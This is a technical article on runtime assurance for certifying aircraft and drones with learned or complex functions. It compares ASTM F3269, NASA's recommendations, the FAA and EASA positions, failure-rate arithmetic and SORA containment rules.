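- **Assurance level.** Developers must build all four components to the level that the safety assessment demands.
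- **Two limits.** Designers set bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a threshold inside them at which the backup takes over. For the quadcopter, the bound is the geofence, and the threshold at 10 metres per second is 18.5 metres from it. If the drone crosses the fence, the runtime assurance has failed, even if every component worked as designed.
- **Timing.** Designers must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
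- **Coverage.** The aircraft may use the system only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can deal with it.

In simplified notation, the coverage is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown before the flight that one monitor works, and each B is the corresponding set for one backup. The formula alone would include a condition in which the monitor detects the danger but calls a backup that can't handle it. Another requirement prevents this by making the monitor select a suitable backup.

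Runtime assurance still needs design-time assurance, because engineers have to establish every M and B before the flight. It shifts that work from the complex function to the parts around it.

An ASTM standard has no legal force of its own, so developers can rely on F3269 only if the regulator accepts it for their aircraft. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. To comply with F3269, developers write its requirements into their own system's specification and then verify them by accepted engineering practices, usually DO-178C for the software. F3269 doesn't cover the integration of software and hardware.

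### NASA's recommendations

Brat and Pai recommend that runtime assurance be simpler than the function it protects and benign, meaning that it does its job without causing harm of its own. A monitor that detected every danger would still not be benign if it sent so many requests to a shared computer that the autopilot's commands arrived late.

Brat and Pai also set two minimums for the monitor's assurance level. It must match the worst outcome the monitor is meant to prevent, and it can't be lower than the level of the function being monitored. Suppose a Level B flight controller has a monitor whose only job is to prevent uncomfortable manoeuvres. Level C might be enough to meet the first minimum. But the monitor can disconnect the controller, so an error in the monitor could cause much more than discomfort. The second minimum raises the monitor to Level B.

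Several of Brat and Pai's recommendations resemble those in DO-178C. Engineers should be able to trace each monitor requirement to the code and back, and they should state safety properties precisely, in formal logic if possible. The safety analysis should include failures of the monitor itself. Engineers should also check that the conditions they assumed during development match those the aircraft will meet, and the aircraft should record data so that they can study interventions afterwards. These recommendations are nonbinding, and Brat and Pai describe them as preliminary advice for regulators and standards bodies.

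### What ASTM and NASA's authors disagree about

ASTM presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for a complex function, but Brat and Pai say it does not replace or eliminate the assurance obligations on that function.

ASTM's reasons are mostly practical. For some useful functions, developers can't produce the evidence that DO-178C requires, however much they spend. Other functions come from the car industry, with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, or from suppliers who won't release the source code. If approval depends on the monitor and the backup, developers can also improve the complex function quickly without repeating the whole certification.

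Brat and Pai reply that developers have to demonstrate the safety of the whole system, including the complex function. Assuring that function gives the aircraft another layer of defence against dangerous interactions between parts of the system. For example, a planner might use so much computing time that a monitor poorly separated from it runs late. Brat and Pai add that machine learning raises assurance problems that runtime assurance does not solve.

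ASTM calls runtime assurance an "alternative" to design-time assurance, but the introduction to F3269 also allows it "in combination with" design-time assurance. The standard advises designers to test the complex function properly and not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai cite this advice in support of their own case, arguing that a regulator needs assurance objectives to judge whether a design is poor. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard's 2021 edition, mention an intermediate option from earlier work by Loyd Hook and others, in which any assurance already done on the complex function earns partial credit.

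The weakness of Brat and Pai's position is that they don't say how much evidence a learned controller would still need. If it needed full Level A evidence, no monitor could make it certifiable. But it may need only a lower level of evidence, and aviation already has rules for that.

### Assigning levels across the architecture

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers have traditionally assigned assurance levels. If a failure would be catastrophic, they can give a simple monitor Level A and the function it checks Level C, provided the two are sufficiently independent. For a primary function with a backup, the older guidance put the primary at Level A and the backup at Level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that engineers could reverse these levels when the primary is a learned function.

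For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the three positions are:

| Position | Complex function | Monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM | No aviation design assurance required | Level A |
| Traditional division | Level C | Level A |
| Brat and Pai | Obligations remain, level not stated | Level A |

All three require the strictest evidence for the monitor and backup. They differ in the middle column, where the traditional division is the most useful. Level C is the highest level that the planned standard ARP6983/ED-324 allows for a learned model. A Level A monitor might therefore allow a learned function to be certified under that standard, although its first edition excludes reinforcement learning. If a failure would be hazardous but not catastrophic, a Level B monitor can lower the complex function to Level D, where a neural network already comes close to meeting DO-178C.

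The certification credit that runtime assurance can earn depends on what the monitor can detect. A simple monitor that rejects bank angles above 60 degrees would still allow a turn towards a mountain at 20 degrees of bank. To catch that turn, the monitor needs terrain data and a prediction of the flight path. Fenn and colleagues warn that such additions make the monitor more complex and can make it harder to verify. If it becomes complex enough, the monitor will be as hard to certify as the function it checks.

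### Where the regulators stand

Neither the FAA nor EASA has settled the dispute with a general rule. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses existing safety assessments to set an assurance level and holds the developer responsible for the system's performance. This approach allows the traditional division of assurance levels, but it doesn't exempt a learned function from assurance just because a monitor is present. The FAA's position is therefore closer to Brat and Pai's.

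Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed an example of a bolder design to F3269, which he describes in a paper with Nagarajan and colleagues. In the example, a learned autopilot keeps adapting as it flies an aircraft with a pilot aboard. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a monitor hands control to a conventional backup. The pilot can also switch the autopilot off or take the controls. The example doesn't represent current FAA policy, which limits early approvals to software that no longer learns.

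For now, developers must negotiate credit project by project. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss the route to certification early. The FAA has also sponsored research by Paul, Prince and colleagues into an approach based on "Overarching Properties", which replaces a long list of objectives with three broad claims: that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. A monitor could be part of the evidence for the third claim.

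EASA's Concept Paper treats a monitor with a conventional backup as "safety risk mitigation". Developers first work through learning assurance and the explainability objectives, then decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection. The monitor therefore adds to the evidence about the learned function, as Brat and Pai recommend.

### Multiplying the failure rates

A simple calculation shows why runtime assurance is attractive. Suppose a learned controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 flight hours, meaning a command that would destroy the aircraft if nothing stopped it. Suppose also that the monitor and backup fail once in a million times when the aircraft needs them. If these failures are independent, the rate of catastrophes is

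10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This failure rate equals the limit for a catastrophic failure of a large airliner, although the controller's rate on its own is a million times higher.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe commands have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a wrong position from a shared satellite receiver. The protection always fails in those cases, so the rate becomes

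10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is 10,000 times the limit. Even a perfect monitor program would hardly change the result, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from the shared cause. Shared causes would add no more than another 10⁻⁹ per hour only if they accounted for at most one unsafe command in a million.

Engineers can reduce the rate by giving the monitor a separate sensor or by improving the complex function. If the complex function issued a tenth as many unsafe commands, the rate would fall by a factor of ten, even if the share with a common cause stayed at 1 per cent. This is a strong argument for Brat and Pai's position, because assurance of the complex function still helps where the monitor can't.

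The calculation also means that updates are not always as easy as ASTM promises. If a new version of the planner issues unsafe commands ten times as often, the accident rate rises tenfold, even with the same monitor. To skip recertification, a developer needs to show at least that the new version doesn't rely on the protection more often than the old one.

### Why such numbers are hard to justify

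The controller's rate of unsafe commands is the easiest of the calculation's three inputs to estimate. If the controller flies 3,000 hours without issuing an unsafe command, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 10⁻³ per hour. The result holds only for that version of the software and for similar flights.

Showing that the protection fails less than once in a million times takes about 3 million interventions without a failure. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, that would require 3 billion flight hours. Auto GCAS made 1,670 test recoveries without a failure, which supports a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 560.

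A simulator can produce 3 million emergencies, but only from faults that engineers thought to include. If nobody has modelled a satellite receiver fault that gives bad data to both the planner and the monitor, the simulation will show no accidents from it, however long it runs. The share of failures that affect both through a common cause is therefore the hardest number to establish, and the result depends on it more than on the reliability of the monitor's code.

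A programming error in the monitor causes a failure whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that expose it, so the probability of failure depends on how often that happens. That frequency may be unknown, and Level A evidence for the monitor doesn't provide it.

Writing the monitor separately doesn't guarantee independence either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that put 27 separately written programs for the same task through a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, probably because some cases are hard for every programmer. A monitor does a different job from the complex function, which helps, but fog or an unusual approach may still be hard for both.

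Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. They note that one report claimed to have done so for a safety-critical aviation application, but the details of its method were withheld from the public.

Runtime assurance credit is therefore easier to defend as a lower assurance level for the complex function than as a factor of a million in an equation.

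### Combining runtime assurance with DO-178C

DO-178C and runtime assurance produce evidence about different things:

| | DO-178C | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Object of evidence** | A program, compared with its requirements | The aircraft's behaviour, compared with stated bounds |
| **Time of evidence** | Before the flight | Before the flight for the monitor and backup, and during the flight for the complex function |
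| **Assumptions** | The requirements are right, and the program runs on the hardware for which engineers verified it | The inputs are accurate enough, the backup can recover the aircraft, and no shared fault defeats the protection |
| **Residual risk** | Wrong or missing requirements, and errors that reviews and tests didn't find | Hazards without a monitor, late detection, shared faults, and harm that the backup causes |

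DO-178C and runtime assurance each cover part of what the other doesn't. For the quadcopter, developers can use DO-178C to show that the monitor's program calls the backup whenever fewer than 18.5 metres remain at 10 metres per second, and that the backup's program issues the right braking commands. They can't use it to show that the planner will choose sensible routes, but this matters less because the monitor checks each route in flight.

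Engineers need flight tests and an analysis of the drone's braking to establish that 18.5 metres is the right distance, because neither method does so. If the drone brakes less strongly than they assumed, even a correctly programmed monitor will act too late.

The strict evidence also has to cover everything that could disable the protection. If the planner and the monitor share a processor, the operating system that separates them needs the monitor's assurance level, because an error in it could let the planner overwrite the monitor's memory. The switch needs the same level because every command passes through it. If developers overlook these parts, a Level A monitor may depend on software that has no assurance evidence.

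### A backup that activates too often

A runtime assurance system can work every time and still make an aircraft unacceptable if it triggers too often. Suppose a company flies 1,000 delivery drones for five hours a day, and each drone's backup stops the motors and opens a parachute. If the monitor triggers once in 100 flight hours, 50 drones a day will come down in gardens and on roads. If one landing in 10,000 injures somebody, there will be an injury about every 200 days, even though no drone ever leaves its permitted area.

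A more reliable monitor wouldn't help if the planner really was about to cross a boundary each time. The company would need a better planner or a backup that can continue the flight. In the 2017 edition, ASTM suggested treating repeated use of the backup during one mission as a sign that the complex function isn't working properly. That is good advice because reliable protection could otherwise hide the planner's poor quality.

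In the 2021 edition, ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent frequent switching. These are recommendations, whereas the limits on the aircraft's behaviour are requirements. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may produce more false alarms. This makes sense if the backup is a harmless hover, but much less sense if it is a violent pull-up or a parachute landing.

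Losing some functions is as dangerous as getting a wrong output from them. If a learned controller keeps an unstable aircraft upright, disconnecting it without an immediate replacement will cause a crash. Fenn and colleagues point out that the simple monitor pattern assumes loss of the function is the lesser concern. Otherwise, the aircraft needs a backup that can take over at once and do essentially the same job. If engineers can certify such a backup, an airline has reason to carry the learned controller only if it brings a benefit, such as lower fuel use, that outweighs the cost of the extra equipment.

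### Passenger aircraft and small drones

The value of runtime assurance depends heavily on what happens after an intervention. A small drone with nobody aboard can often end its flight in a field, but a passenger aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its backup must be able to complete the flight or hand over safely to a pilot.

European rules for medium-risk drone flights make use of this difference. Operators apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities. They define the operational volume in which the drone will fly and a ground buffer around it. Containment requirements protect people beyond the buffer. JARUS published the current version, SORA 2.5, in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025. The required level of containment is low, medium or high, depending partly on the size of the drone and how many people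 are in the neighbouring area.

The previous version, SORA 2.0, had two tiers of such requirements. Under the stricter tier, the probability of the drone leaving the operational volume had to be below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, and no single failure could be allowed to take it beyond the ground buffer. Developers had to follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly take it beyond that buffer.

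Operators can test a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour directly. If 100 drones each fly 300 hours and none leaves its volume, the operator can be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit. The earlier example, in which 1 per cent of unsafe commands had a shared cause, would also meet it if the unsafe commands were ones that take a drone out of its volume, because the rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is a tenth of the limit. The drone limit covers departures from the volume, which usually hurt nobody, whereas the airliner limit covers crashes that kill many people.

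The drone could still fail to meet the rule on single failures, however low its average failure rate. If the planner and the geofence monitor use the same satellite receiver, one wrong position could take the drone past the buffer. The developers would need another position source or a separate way to end the flight.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe how the German Aerospace Center applied this approach in ALAADy, a feasibility study for delivering cargo by unmanned aircraft at low altitude. The route crosses unpopulated land, and a monitor checks that the aircraft stays inside a geofence around it. If the aircraft violates the geofence, the system terminates the flight to keep the aircraft from reaching a populated area. The operator accepts the loss of the aircraft and its cargo, but could not do so with passengers aboard.

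ASTM's position is most convincing here. The containment software needs proper evidence, but it is acceptable for the planner to be much harder to verify because its worst mistake usually brings the aircraft down in an empty field. ASTM also has a less demanding practice for drone software, F3201, which it began to revise in March 2025. According to ASTM's *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025), the changes will support flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

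However, the credit covers only the hazard that the monitor controls. A geofence doesn't stop a drone from hitting a light aircraft or a hiker inside the permitted area, so SORA has separate requirements for those risks. The credit also shrinks as the consequences grow. A large cargo drone over a city has no empty field where it can end its flight. If the risk on the ground is too high for SORA, the drone needs certification much as a crewed aircraft does.
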